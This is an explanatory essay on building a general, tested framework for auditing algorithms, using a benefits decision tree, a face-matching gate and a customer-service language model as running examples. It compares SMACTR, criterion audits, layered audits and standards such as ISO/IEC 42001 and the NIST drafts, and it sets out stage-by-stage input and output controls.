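# Designing a Tested Audit Framework for Many Kinds of Algorithm

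## What is an algorithm audit, and what would make a framework general and tested?

An algorithm audit assesses a computer system against stated requirements so that others can hold someone to account for what the system does. The system may be anything that processes data automatically to make or inform decisions, such as a formula that sets insurance premiums, software that ranks job applicants, or a chatbot. Regulators, companies, journalists and academics all conduct audits, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

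Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, offer one of the stricter definitions. The assessor must be independent of the team that built the system and must compare a named target, ideally one in real use, with explicit expectations. The purpose, announced or not, must be accountability. This rules out much research. When Birhane and colleagues collected academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, they excluded papers that treated fairness in the abstract and papers about hypothetical models that the researchers had trained themselves, which left 341 papers. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, adds that the standard must exist before the audit begins, whether it is a law, a company policy or a technical benchmark.

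An audit standard is a published set of requirements that an audit, or the system under audit, must meet. Before auditors can use a standard, someone must break it down into audit criteria, which are single requirements specific enough for evidence to show whether the system meets them. For example, the vague requirement "The system must be fair" could become the criterion "The system refuses eligible applicants at the same rate in every district, to within one percentage point." An audit framework is the fixed set of stages, roles, criteria and report forms that auditors use.

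A benchmark run is narrower than an audit. It tests a model on a fixed set of cases and produces a score, which an auditor may use as evidence, but it sets no pass mark and makes nobody accountable for the result. In an impact assessment, an organisation predicts whom a system could harm and how badly, usually for its own use. Certification follows an audit, when an approved body attests that a system meets a standard. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four UK regulators reported that specific rules and standards were missing outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. They concluded that without an agreed standard, an audit can give advice but not assurance. Assurance, the wider term, means justified confidence in a system, or the work of producing that confidence, and it covers how developers built the system as well as how it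 performs.

### Three systems to audit

A benefits office sorts applications with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the household's income is below the limit, whether anyone in it has a disability, and whether the applicant has lived in the district for a year. The tree uses the application form to assign one of three routes: pay, refuse, or send to a caseworker. An error is a route other than the one the benefit rules prescribe for that household. It can come from a wrong question in the tree or a wrong figure on the form. The office changes the tree when the rules or income limits change, perhaps once or twice a year. With ten questions there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers, so an auditor can try every one.

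A face-matching gate at a building entrance takes in a camera image and the stored photograph of the person whose pass has touched the reader. Software turns each picture into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and opens the gate if the similarity reaches a threshold. There are two kinds of error, each with its own rate:

false match rate = strangers admitted ÷ strangers who try another person's pass

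false non-match rate = employees refused ÷ employees who try their own pass

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so an accuracy figure means little to an auditor who does not know the threshold. At a false non-match rate of 1%, a building with 2,000 entries a day wrongly turns an employee away about 20 times a day. The rates can also differ between groups of people. Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, describes an audit of three commercial products that perform a related task, guessing gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The gate also changes whenever the supplier updates its software, say a few times a year.

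The third system answers a company's customers using a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from patterns learned in a very large body of writing. It receives the customer's message, the company's instructions and any documents the software looks up. It responds in free text, and may answer the same question differently the next time. An error may be a false statement, a breach of company policy, a leak of another customer's data or a refusal to help with an ordinary request. The auditor has to define a correct answer before counting errors.

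Danaé Metaxa's research group at the University of Pennsylvania did that work for abortion law, as Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). The group compiled the US states' laws, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions people might really ask, and compared the answers with the laws. Accuracy averaged about 78% but ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. An audit that required only 75% accuracy on average would have cleared the chatbots despite their errors about North Dakota. That would be a false pass, an audit result that clears a system with the fault the auditor was looking for.

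Language models also change fast. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum noted that some organisations update machine-learning models weekly or daily, with no guarantee that earlier test results still hold. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A company that rents its model from one of these suppliers may have no control over when the model changes.

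### Who audits, and what they examine

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in the field, sorts auditors by their relationship to the system's owner. First-party auditors work for the developer. They have the best access, but outsiders seldom see what they find, though in 2018 the public learned that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Second-party auditors work under contract with the owner, as the researchers Wilson and Mislove did when they examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. Third-party auditors have no contract with the owner. ProPublica's journalists, for example, showed that a score used in US courts falsely marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

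A customer can also audit a supplier. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the medical device industry, where supplier audits cover the components a manufacturer buys.

Authors define these labels differently. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract internal. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. The difference matters to readers of audit reports. pymetrics marketed its study as a third-party audit, although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a check by the product team itself evaluation or assurance rather than an audit.

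Audits also differ in what they examine. A process audit looks at how an organisation builds and manages a system, while a technology audit looks at what the system does, mainly by testing it. For the benefits tree, a process auditor would ask who turned the rules into questions and who approved the last change. A technology auditor would feed in all 1,024 combinations and compare the routes with the rules. The process audit could find excellent paperwork and miss a wrong income limit in the tree. The technology audit would catch that error but could miss that anyone in the office can edit the tree after it passes. Mökander found that both kinds of audit are the subject of thriving research, but that researchers in the two areas seldom interact. Kim and colleagues combine both kinds in one framework, but concede that they have not shown that a good process causes good results.

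A technology audit is limited by the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the code, the parameters (the numbers a model has learned) or other internal workings. Black-box testing can show that a gate refuses some groups too often, but generally not why.

Both process and technology auditors may examine individual safeguards. An input control is a check on what enters a running system or a stage of its development, such as a rule that rejects a form with a negative income. An output control is a check on what leaves it, such as a filter that blocks an answer containing an account number. A stage gate is a point in development that a system can pass only after specified checks succeed.

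### From field experiments to audits during development

Algorithm auditing grew mainly out of two different practices, financial auditing and the audit study, a field experiment on discrimination. Mökander dates modern financial auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. He places the first audit studies in the 1950s and Metaxa places them in the 1960s, while *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. In an audit study, researchers write two applications that differ only in a sign of race or gender, such as the name, and toss a coin to decide which landlord or employer receives which. In one 2004 study, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks.

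An early case involving a computer was that of SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that its search results favoured American's flights and gathered data to prove it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated, and in 1984 it ordered operators of booking systems to disclose, on request, the criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight each criterion carried.

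In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies to investigate online platforms. They recognized that the housing experiments had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, while an algorithm audit usually assesses one platform. Journalists and academics later audited many such systems from outside, after they had been released and had already affected people.

Audits then moved into development. In 2020 Raji and colleagues published SMACTR, a framework for internal auditors to follow a system while their company builds it. Kim and colleagues propose that outside assessors return after every stage if time allows. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see confidential material at the leading AI companies both during development and after release. Some legislators, including New York City's, have made certain audits compulsory.

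### Four demands on a framework

A framework for auditing the benefits tree, the face gate and the language model must meet five requirements, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others. It must be general, so that auditors can apply it to many kinds of system. Auditors must apply it consistently, taking the same steps to the same depth for every client. Its results must be repeatable (the same auditor, using the same procedure on the same system, gets the same result) and reproducible (different auditors also get that result). The framework must also be tested, meaning that people have tried it and shown that it finds faults.

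Generality is the easiest to achieve. A single sheet that asks whether a system is safe, fair and transparent fits all three examples. But one auditor may spend an hour on it and another a month, they may reach opposite answers, and nobody may have checked whether using the sheet uncovers problems. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. About a tenth of these documents state that their approach suits any algorithm, and nearly two-thirds propose an approach rather than apply an existing one.

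An inspection firm might use the same form, with the same questions in the same order, at every face gate it visits. Its practice is consistent, but the form fits only face gates, and the firm may never have tried it on one with a known fault. If the last question is whether the error rates are "acceptable", two inspectors who followed every step can still disagree.

Stable results don't guarantee a sound audit either. Suppose a script sends the language model 500 fixed questions, turns off the randomness in its replies and marks them against a fixed answer key. As long as the model stays the same, anyone who runs the script should get the same score. But the script covers only one product, and the company may run it before some releases but not others. If all 500 questions are about opening hours, the score doesn't show whether the model gives false advice about refunds. The script then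 lacks validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the property the criterion is about, and it can wrongly pass the model every time.

A procedure can also have a record of finding faults without being written down or general. A skilled investigator may catch most of the errors that colleagues plant in a benefits decision tree, using steps that change from case to case and that nobody has recorded. Those trials are evidence only about that investigator and that kind of system.

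How much testing a framework needs depends on what is claimed for it. Kim and colleagues count a framework as effective if it diagnoses problems, suggests suitable remedies and improves practice. To show all three, they would want a randomised study over several years that compares systems under the framework with systems under other approaches or none. They instead tried their framework on two systems and interviewed six experts, and they describe this evidence as exploratory. Even that is more evidence than most tools for responsible AI have. About two-thirds of the tools in an earlier review they cite came with no evidence of usability or effectiveness. Showing only that a framework finds faults takes less testing, because the trial can stop at the diagnosis.

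### Why there is no single practice

Nandi attributes the lack of a coherent audit practice to the range of technology in AI systems, which may combine machine learning, image analysis or language processing with other software and statistics. In a review of only 58 documents, Davis and colleagues counted ten types of algorithm and more than 28 distinct approaches, including scorecards, protocols, simulations and plug-ins.

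Diversity cannot be the whole explanation, because financial auditors also deal with it. A bakery and an airline are very different businesses, but both report in money and under shared accounting rules. Some of what algorithm auditors lack is likewise institutional. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists a lack of standard tools and metrics, and poor documentation, among the obstacles, and the UK regulators found that auditors could enter the market without any check on their quality. Audits also differ in purpose, as a professional firm's tends to reassure while an activist's aims to expose problems. All of this could be true even if every algorithm worked the same way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, 2024) takes the financial audit as a model and shows that this approach can produce criteria for at least one class of system, hiring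 algorithms.

But the errors of different algorithms have no common unit, as financial errors do in money. A wrongly refused benefit, a stranger let into the building and a false sentence about refunds cannot be added together, and each requires a different kind of evidence. The auditor can check every case in the decision tree, must estimate the gate's error rates from a sample, and has to define a correct answer before testing the language model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that the right approach to audit will vary case by case. If so, a general framework would have to fix the stages, the roles and the way auditors write criteria, but let the tests differ from system to system.

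## How can one framework cover very different systems?

The usual solution is to keep everything about an audit the same except the tests. The criteria are general, and someone turns each one into a test that suits the technology. An organisation that ran all three example systems (the benefits tree, the face gate and the language model) could use one form with blanks for the criterion, the measure, the test data, the pass mark, the result and the auditor's opinion. The entries for each system would have little in common.

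Two published frameworks address this in detail. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presents SMACTR, which is for auditors inside the company building a system. Lam's criterion audit is for outsiders who check a system against a law.

### SMACTR: five stages and their documents

The framework's name comes from its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, written by the auditors, the engineering and product teams, or both. The auditors compare the system with the company's own declared principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination, because Raji and colleagues could not find a more formal standard. Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional consultancy and its two clients. One wants software to screen for child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take a picture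 when the customer smiles.

In the scoping stage, the auditors review the product team's requirements document, its statement of principles, and similar systems elsewhere. They barely examine the system itself. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who could be harmed and how badly. The photo booth might annoy or exclude a customer, while a bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

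Next, the auditors list the people involved, map the development process and write an overview of the engineering. They also review records of earlier versions and interview the engineers, because decisions that each look sensible, such as the choice of a dataset, can combine badly. They then begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the foreseeable ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. One failure listed for the photo booth is that it would exclude autistic customers and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

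In the artifact collection stage, the auditors use a checklist to find out whether the developers have produced the documents they should have. These include a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains, and a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the team to write them or may write them themselves. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that about 78% of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under.

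The auditors wait until this stage to do most of their testing. They start from the most serious entries in the failure analysis and try to provoke those failures. They might show the smile detector pictures chosen to confuse it, or give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether its scores vary with race or income. The auditors then have test results and a chart that rates each risk high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity. Raji and colleagues expect the tests to differ greatly between systems and prescribe no fixed set.

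In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They gather all the documents into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and write a summary report. The invented consultancy could approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and turning the automatic trigger off by default. It might stall or cancel the screening tool.

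Raji and colleagues call the procedure "validated", but they report no audit of a real product. Their cases show what the paperwork looks like but cannot show that SMACTR finds faults, because the framework's designers also invented the faults.

SMACTR would need some adjustment for the three running examples. The benefits tree has no training data, so a datasheet would be empty. Its auditors would need the benefit rules and a record of which rule each question came from. A more serious gap affects all three systems. When auditors find that a system works less well for one group, the engineers will want to know how small the difference must be to be acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise that question but don't answer it, though they suggest that ethics could borrow the idea of a tolerable level of risk from safety engineering.

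### The criterion audit: from a law to an opinion

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules and gives an opinion in a standard form. Lam's criterion audit applies the same logic to algorithms. It starts from a law or other published requirement, and a system complies only if it meets every criterion derived from that requirement.

The audit has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works and which parts of it the law covers. Second, the company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. Third, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Fourth, the auditor publishes a report with a finding on every criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate that records the outcome.

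Lam's worked example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a bias audit. Lam derived 14 criteria from it: eight about statistics, three about who in the company is responsible for bias, and three about how the company assesses risks. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. Lam added the other six criteria because researchers have repeatedly found that statistics alone give too narrow a picture of discrimination.

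One of the eight statistical criteria shows how a legal phrase becomes something an auditor can check. The law requires impact ratios for groups defined by race or ethnicity, by sex and by both together:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the impact ratio for women is 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73. Lam's criterion requires the company to disclose the ratio, and a sub-criterion requires it to justify any ratio below 0.8. Other sub-criteria require the company to explain why its definition of "selected" is appropriate, use recent data and give margins of error.

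Even this criterion leaves room for judgement. If the tool treated men and women alike, samples of this size would still produce a gap of eight points or more about one time in eleven. Lam specifies which significance test the company must use but not what result is required, so the auditor has to decide whether chance is a good enough explanation for the gap.

Under the 14 criteria, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence, which Lam calls indirect verification. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. Indirect verification costs less when a company has its own audit team, and Lam suggests that documents from an internal audit such as SMACTR could serve as evidence. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

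The auditor's opinion is the part of financial auditing that transfers least well to algorithms. Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion with fixed meanings, including the disclaimer, in which they explain why they are giving no opinion. Lam found no widely accepted equivalent for algorithms, although auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act must choose between "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Without agreed meanings, readers cannot tell how much assurance a pass provides.

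The criterion audit has been used in practice, whereas SMACTR was illustrated with invented cases. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that has sold audits under the New York law since 2022. They therefore have a commercial interest in the method, and they do not report how many faults it has found. They also warn that their criteria assume hiring tools built in certain ways. The audit's five steps would suit any of the three running examples, but its eight statistical criteria would not suit the customer-service model because it does not select people.

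### Auditing in layers

Often no single organisation is responsible for the whole system. A company that uses a rented language model to answer customers controls its own instructions and documents, while the supplier controls the model. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes three linked audits for this situation. A governance audit examines how the supplier manages its work. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product that uses the model. Auditors share findings across the three audits, so someone who finds false refund advice in the product can ask whether the company supplied an outdated policy or the model ignored a current one.

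The main argument for layers is that knowledge about a system is divided in the same way. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), a developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use it. The end user knows the purpose and setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

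Layers also suit the face gate, because the software supplier can measure error rates in a laboratory and the building's owner can test the gate with its actual camera, lighting and threshold. Layers add little for the benefits tree, which the same office writes and uses. Their weakness is that two audits can both miss a fault. If the supplier tests at one threshold and the building uses another, both audits may be accurate and still miss how often the gate turns employees away. NIST gives a similar example of an organisation that assesses only the security of its model and learns nothing about the infrastructure around it.

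### The general standards in late 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established general standard for AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2023, and the European edition dates from 18 March 2026. It covers management systems, which are the arrangements an organisation uses to direct and keep improving its work on AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI, whatever its size or type (ISO/IEC, 2026).

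The standard is this broad because it sets requirements for the organisation, so an audit against it checks the organisation's processes and can miss faults in the systems themselves. The standard might not apply to the benefits office at all, because a decision tree that officials wrote by hand may not count as AI.

Companies can already obtain certificates. DQS (2026), a certification firm, announced in February that a US accreditation board had authorised it to issue them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for the certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, aims to make certifiers competent, consistent and reliable. ISO/IEC (2025) also include rules and worked examples for calculating the length of an audit, which should make certifiers more consistent.

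NIST's testing standard is much less advanced. NIST published an outline in 2025, took comments until 12 September of that year, and still listed the standard as an outline on 30 July 2026. A NIST consortium has a task group for the standard, and NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August. NIST plans to send the finished draft as a proposal to a US standards committee, which may put it forward internationally. Experts from other countries could then change it.

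The outline's definitions are still useful. NIST defines testing as measuring a specified characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure, and treats it as only one method of evaluation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the benefits office gives its programmer the wrong income limit and the programmer copies it exactly, the tree passes verification but fails validation.

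NIST intends the standard to apply to every sector and every type of AI system, so the standard will not prescribe test methods. NIST says systems vary too much and the methods are changing too fast.

In August 2026 NIST released a more developed draft on the same subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. It covers statistical models, language models and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The framework has the same four stages for every system, but the organisation using it chooses the tests. Marks (2026) lists the stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The organisation states what it wants to know about a system ("articulate and organize"), builds suitable tests ("define and construct"), runs them ("apply and measure") and interprets the results ("synthesize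 and interrogate").

### One criterion, three tests

The criterion "Errors must not fall more heavily on one group without justification" is general enough for all three running examples. Before testing it, someone has to decide which error to count, which groups to compare, what data to use and how large a gap to allow. The table gives one reasonable set of choices. The figures in the table and the results below are invented.

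| | Benefits tree | Face gate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The tree refuses an eligible household | The gate refuses an employee who uses their own pass | The model gives a wrong answer about refunds |
| Groups | Households with and without a disabled member | Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned employees | Customers fluent in English and customers still learning it |
| Measure | Share of eligible households refused | False non-match rate at the threshold in use | Share of answers that are wrong |
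| Test data | All 1,024 combinations of answers, weighted by last year's applications | 5,000 entries per group at the building's own gate | 300 questions in two versions, each asked five times |
| Pass mark | No gap that comes from a question in the tree | Gap under 0.5 percentage points, even at the top of the margin of error | Gap under 2 percentage points, even at the top of the margin of error |

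The benefits tree is the simplest case. The auditor runs all 1,024 combinations of answers and finds six for which the tree refuses a household that is eligible under the rules. Some combinations are far more common than others, so the auditor counts how often these six occurred. Last year, 120 of the 2,000 eligible households with a disabled member gave one of those six sets of answers, as did 160 of the 8,000 other eligible households. The error rates are 6% and 2%, and the tree fails. The result needs no margin of error, because the auditor has counted every case. The pass mark can be strict, because the office can easily correct a question and has no good reason to leave it wrong.

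This test finds only the tree's own mistakes. If clerks often mistype the incomes of self-employed applicants, the tree will apply the rules correctly to the wrong figures. To find those errors, a caseworker would have to decide a sample of applications again by hand. The choice of groups also depends on what the office records. The form asks about disability but may not ask about ethnicity, in which case the auditor would need another source. Lam's criteria allow a company to infer such information if it discloses and justifies the method.

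For the face gate, the auditor has to estimate the rates from a sample. Suppose the gate wrongly refuses lighter-skinned employees 50 times in 5,000 entries and darker-skinned employees 90 times in 5,000. The rates are 1.0% and 1.8%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, and would be wider if the same employees went through repeatedly. The top of the interval is above 0.5, so the gate fails.

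The wording of the pass mark matters as much as the number. Suppose the auditor had recorded only 500 entries per group, with 5 and 9 wrongful refusals. The rates would be the same, but the margin of error would run from about −0.7 to 2.3 points. The system would still fail the gate, because so little data cannot rule out a large gap. If the pass mark were "no statistically significant difference", the system would pass with this small test and fail with the larger one, so the supplier would benefit from testing less.

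The company might try to justify the gap by arguing that a lower threshold would reduce refusals but admit more strangers. The auditor would have to ask whether better lighting at the gate could close the gap without admitting more strangers. Raji and colleagues describe the choice between two kinds of error as a question of values, which nobody can settle without first stating the organisation's values.

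The language model is harder to audit because it has no single task. Customers ask it about refunds, deliveries, complaints and anything else, but the table covers only refunds. The auditor also cannot see who is writing, so someone must write each question twice, once in fluent English and once as a learner might write it. Both versions must mean exactly the same thing, or the two groups will have asked different questions.

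Suppose 90 of the 1,500 answers to fluent customers are wrong, and 135 of the 1,500 to learners. The error rates are 6% and 9%, so the model does not meet the pass mark in the table. But these counts depend on what the graders accept as correct. The company's policy might let managers decide whether to accept returns of opened goods. If a customer asks about returning an opened kettle, the model might answer "usually yes", tell the customer to ask in the shop, or ask what is wrong with the kettle. A grader could defend any of these replies. If two graders disagree about 5% of the answers, they disagree about 75 in each group, which is more than the difference of 45 wrong answers between the groups.

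If the auditor used only questions with one right answer, the graders would agree more often, but the test would leave out the discretionary cases, where there is most room for unequal treatment. NIST describes the same trade-off, noting that a simpler concept may give more reliable results but make the test less valid. It also accepts that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria, and that some characteristics of systems based on language models are probably impossible to establish with certainty. A form for every kind of system therefore needs a "could not determine" option, like the financial auditor's disclaimer. Otherwise auditors will have to record a pass or a fail that they cannot support.

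### When general wording decides nothing

These results depended on how the auditor applied the general criterion, not on its wording. Another auditor could have truthfully claimed to apply the same criterion by using Lam's 0.8 threshold to compare how often the face gate admits each group. The admission rates are 99.0% and 98.2%, a ratio of 0.99, which is far above 0.8. Under that threshold, the gate could refuse one darker-skinned employee in five and one lighter-skinned employee in a hundred without anyone having to justify the difference. A threshold that flags large gaps in hiring, where most applicants fail, flags almost nothing at a gate that admits nearly everyone.

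Lam recognises this problem in the law itself, where requirements that are too broad make the audit ineffective and requirements that are too narrow reduce it to a checklist. Report forms involve the same choice. In *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), NIST first asks reviewers how to balance detail and flexibility in the templates, and which parts to make compulsory. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the resulting templates as the project's first full draft.

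Marks, a technology risk consultant, defends flexibility. After years of assessments, Marks concluded that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. A fixed list of tests encourages this, and developers may tune their systems to pass. Marks would rather ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose those measurements, what limited the results and what nobody tested.

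These are good questions for a manager who wants to understand a system. But an audit also has to serve outsiders, and for them flexibility has a drawback. SMACTR uses the company's own principles as the standard, and TEVV-Athlon bases its tests on the organisation's own objectives. A supplier that can choose between error rates and admission rates after seeing the results can pick whichever lets its system pass. The framework can prevent this and still leave the measure and the pass mark open if it requires someone other than the system's owner to set and publish them before testing starts. Lam's rule that the criteria must be public partly meets this requirement.

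### General or sector-specific?

Some designers would write a separate framework for each sector, because people within a sector often agree on what an error is, which data to use and how much risk to accept. Raji and colleagues cite the aerospace industry's limit for critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use. No single failure limit could apply to systems for benefits, building entry and refund advice.

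Sector rules can also account for a system's purpose. In medicine, the level of control depends on a device's intended use, so a tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. Raji and colleagues note that the same algorithm could identify cats or tumours, with drastically different risks. A framework organised by technology would put both uses in the same category.

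Guidance for one technology has the advantage that it can go into detail about method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft on one kind of test, automated benchmarks, for language models and AI agents. A document this narrow can address problems that do not arise in a benefits office.

The case against separate frameworks is partly practical. Lam points out that many organisations rely on dozens or even hundreds of algorithms. One language model may answer questions about hiring, health and benefits, and some systems belong to no obvious sector. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) interviewed auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm who already drew their questions from several frameworks. The auditors found it hard to combine the questions and to decide which were relevant to a client.

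Sewandono merged 14 frameworks into one general list of questions under seven principles. To shorten the list for a particular system, the auditor asks the people it affects which topics matter most to them, much as companies do when they decide what to include in a sustainability report. Sewandono tried this in a mock audit of Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, taking the point of view of the people being monitored, and produced a shorter list about privacy, transparency and fairness. The mock audit showed that someone could carry out the procedure, but it could not show whether the dropped questions would have revealed a fault.

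Supporters of general frameworks also argue that shared criteria make systems comparable. Lam expects consistent procedures and published results to let people compare audits. A city that ran all three example systems would want to know which to fix first. In the worked example, errors were 3 times as common for the worse-off group with the benefits tree, 1.8 times with the gate and 1.5 times with the language model. Ranking the systems by these ratios would be a mistake, because they don't measure how much harm each error does. An employee whom the gate refuses can usually try again, but a household wrongly refused benefits may go without money for months.

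The city can instead compare whether each system met a pass mark set in advance, whether whoever set it was independent of the system's owner, how strong the evidence was, and whether the owner repaired what the auditor found. A general framework can require this information for every system. People who know benefits, building security or customer service would still have to choose the errors to measure, the data to use and the pass marks.

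## What can be checked at each stage, on the way in and on the way out?

An auditor who sees only the finished system can test what it does, but may struggle to find out why. Faults often start months earlier, with a mislabelled photograph or a requirement that nobody questioned. Checks during development can catch such faults before anyone builds on them and leave records for later auditors.

There is no agreed list of stages. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 19, from defining the problem to retiring the system, while Kim and colleagues use eight. Seven are enough for the three running examples. Each of the seven stages has an input control, an output control and someone in charge of its stage gate. The table shows one reasonable arrangement.

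| Stage | Input control | Output control | Evidence kept | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Compare the stated need with the law and with how people do the task now | Requirements have measurable pass marks | Signed requirements, alternatives considered | Senior manager responsible for the service |
| Data collection | Origin, format and range of each record | Group coverage and label quality of the whole dataset | Datasheet, log of rejected records, labelling instructions | Data manager and an expert on the task |
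| Training | Only approved data, with no test cases in it | Model beats a simple alternative on data it has not seen | Versions of data, code and settings | Development lead |
| Testing | Sealed test set, correct model version | Error rates overall and by group, calibration, changed-input tests | Test set, raw results, list of failures | Tester who does not report to the development lead |
| Integration | Every part is the version that passed its own tests | The whole system works in realistic conditions | Full configuration, test logs | Owner of the whole system |
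| Release | All earlier gates passed, known faults listed | A limited trial succeeds and staff can switch back | Signed approval with any conditions | Senior manager, advised by the tester |
| Operation | Checks on requests and incoming data | Filters, error monitoring, appeals | Logs, incidents, record of changes | Operations manager with power to switch the system off |

Auditors cannot examine every risk at every stage. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a risk catalogue for auditors, tags each risk with the stage at which an auditor can best assess it: preparing the data, training the model or using the system. A comprehensive audit typically covers ten to thirty of the listed risks.

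### Who decides, and what they record

Stopping a project at problem definition wastes less than stopping it at any other stage. Kim and colleagues would ask the organisation's leaders which alternatives without AI they considered. The owner of the building, for example, might find that an ordinary card reader is enough. They grade the process and the outcome separately. When they grade how the system fits into the organisation, a team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task today, and the lowest outcome grade if the existing arrangement is better on every relevant count.

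Kim and colleagues list six groups involved in a system, including its leaders, its developers and the people it affects, but do not prescribe who is responsible for what, because that varies between systems. In Canada's federal government, who must approve a system depends on its potential impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including sets of rules, so it would cover the benefits tree. The rules took effect in 2019, and AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy, gives the text as enacted in April 2023. Under that text, a department completes a questionnaire before it puts a system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers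 place the system at one of four impact levels. The two lower levels need no special approval. Level III needs approval from the department's deputy head, and level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire itself, and a lower score means it doesn't need approval from anyone senior. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance before the system goes into use. That would make it clearer who is to blame for a wrong answer, but it would not add an outside check on the answers.

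Whoever decides should leave a record that someone else can follow. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) specifies such a record for automated gates. It contains each measured value, the threshold, the rule that set the threshold, the decision (pass, block or throttle), and the time. It also links to the evidence and includes the signer's identity and a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The paper reports no results from using this design, so it doesn't show whether such gates stop bad systems.

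An auditor can look for evidence of that in the organisation's history. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests searching for documented cases in which a company's safety rules halted or substantially changed a decision. If a gate has passed every version for three years, it may be ineffective, or the developers may be very good.

### Checking what goes in

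Data origin records show where each item came from, when someone collected it, what permission covers its use and what has happened to it since. If the customer-service model gives an outdated refund period, an auditor can use these records to trace the answer to a document, find out who added it and see why nobody removed it. The same paper on internal audit recommends this kind of tracing as a test of the records themselves. If an auditor picks a troubling output and cannot trace it back, the records have a gap.

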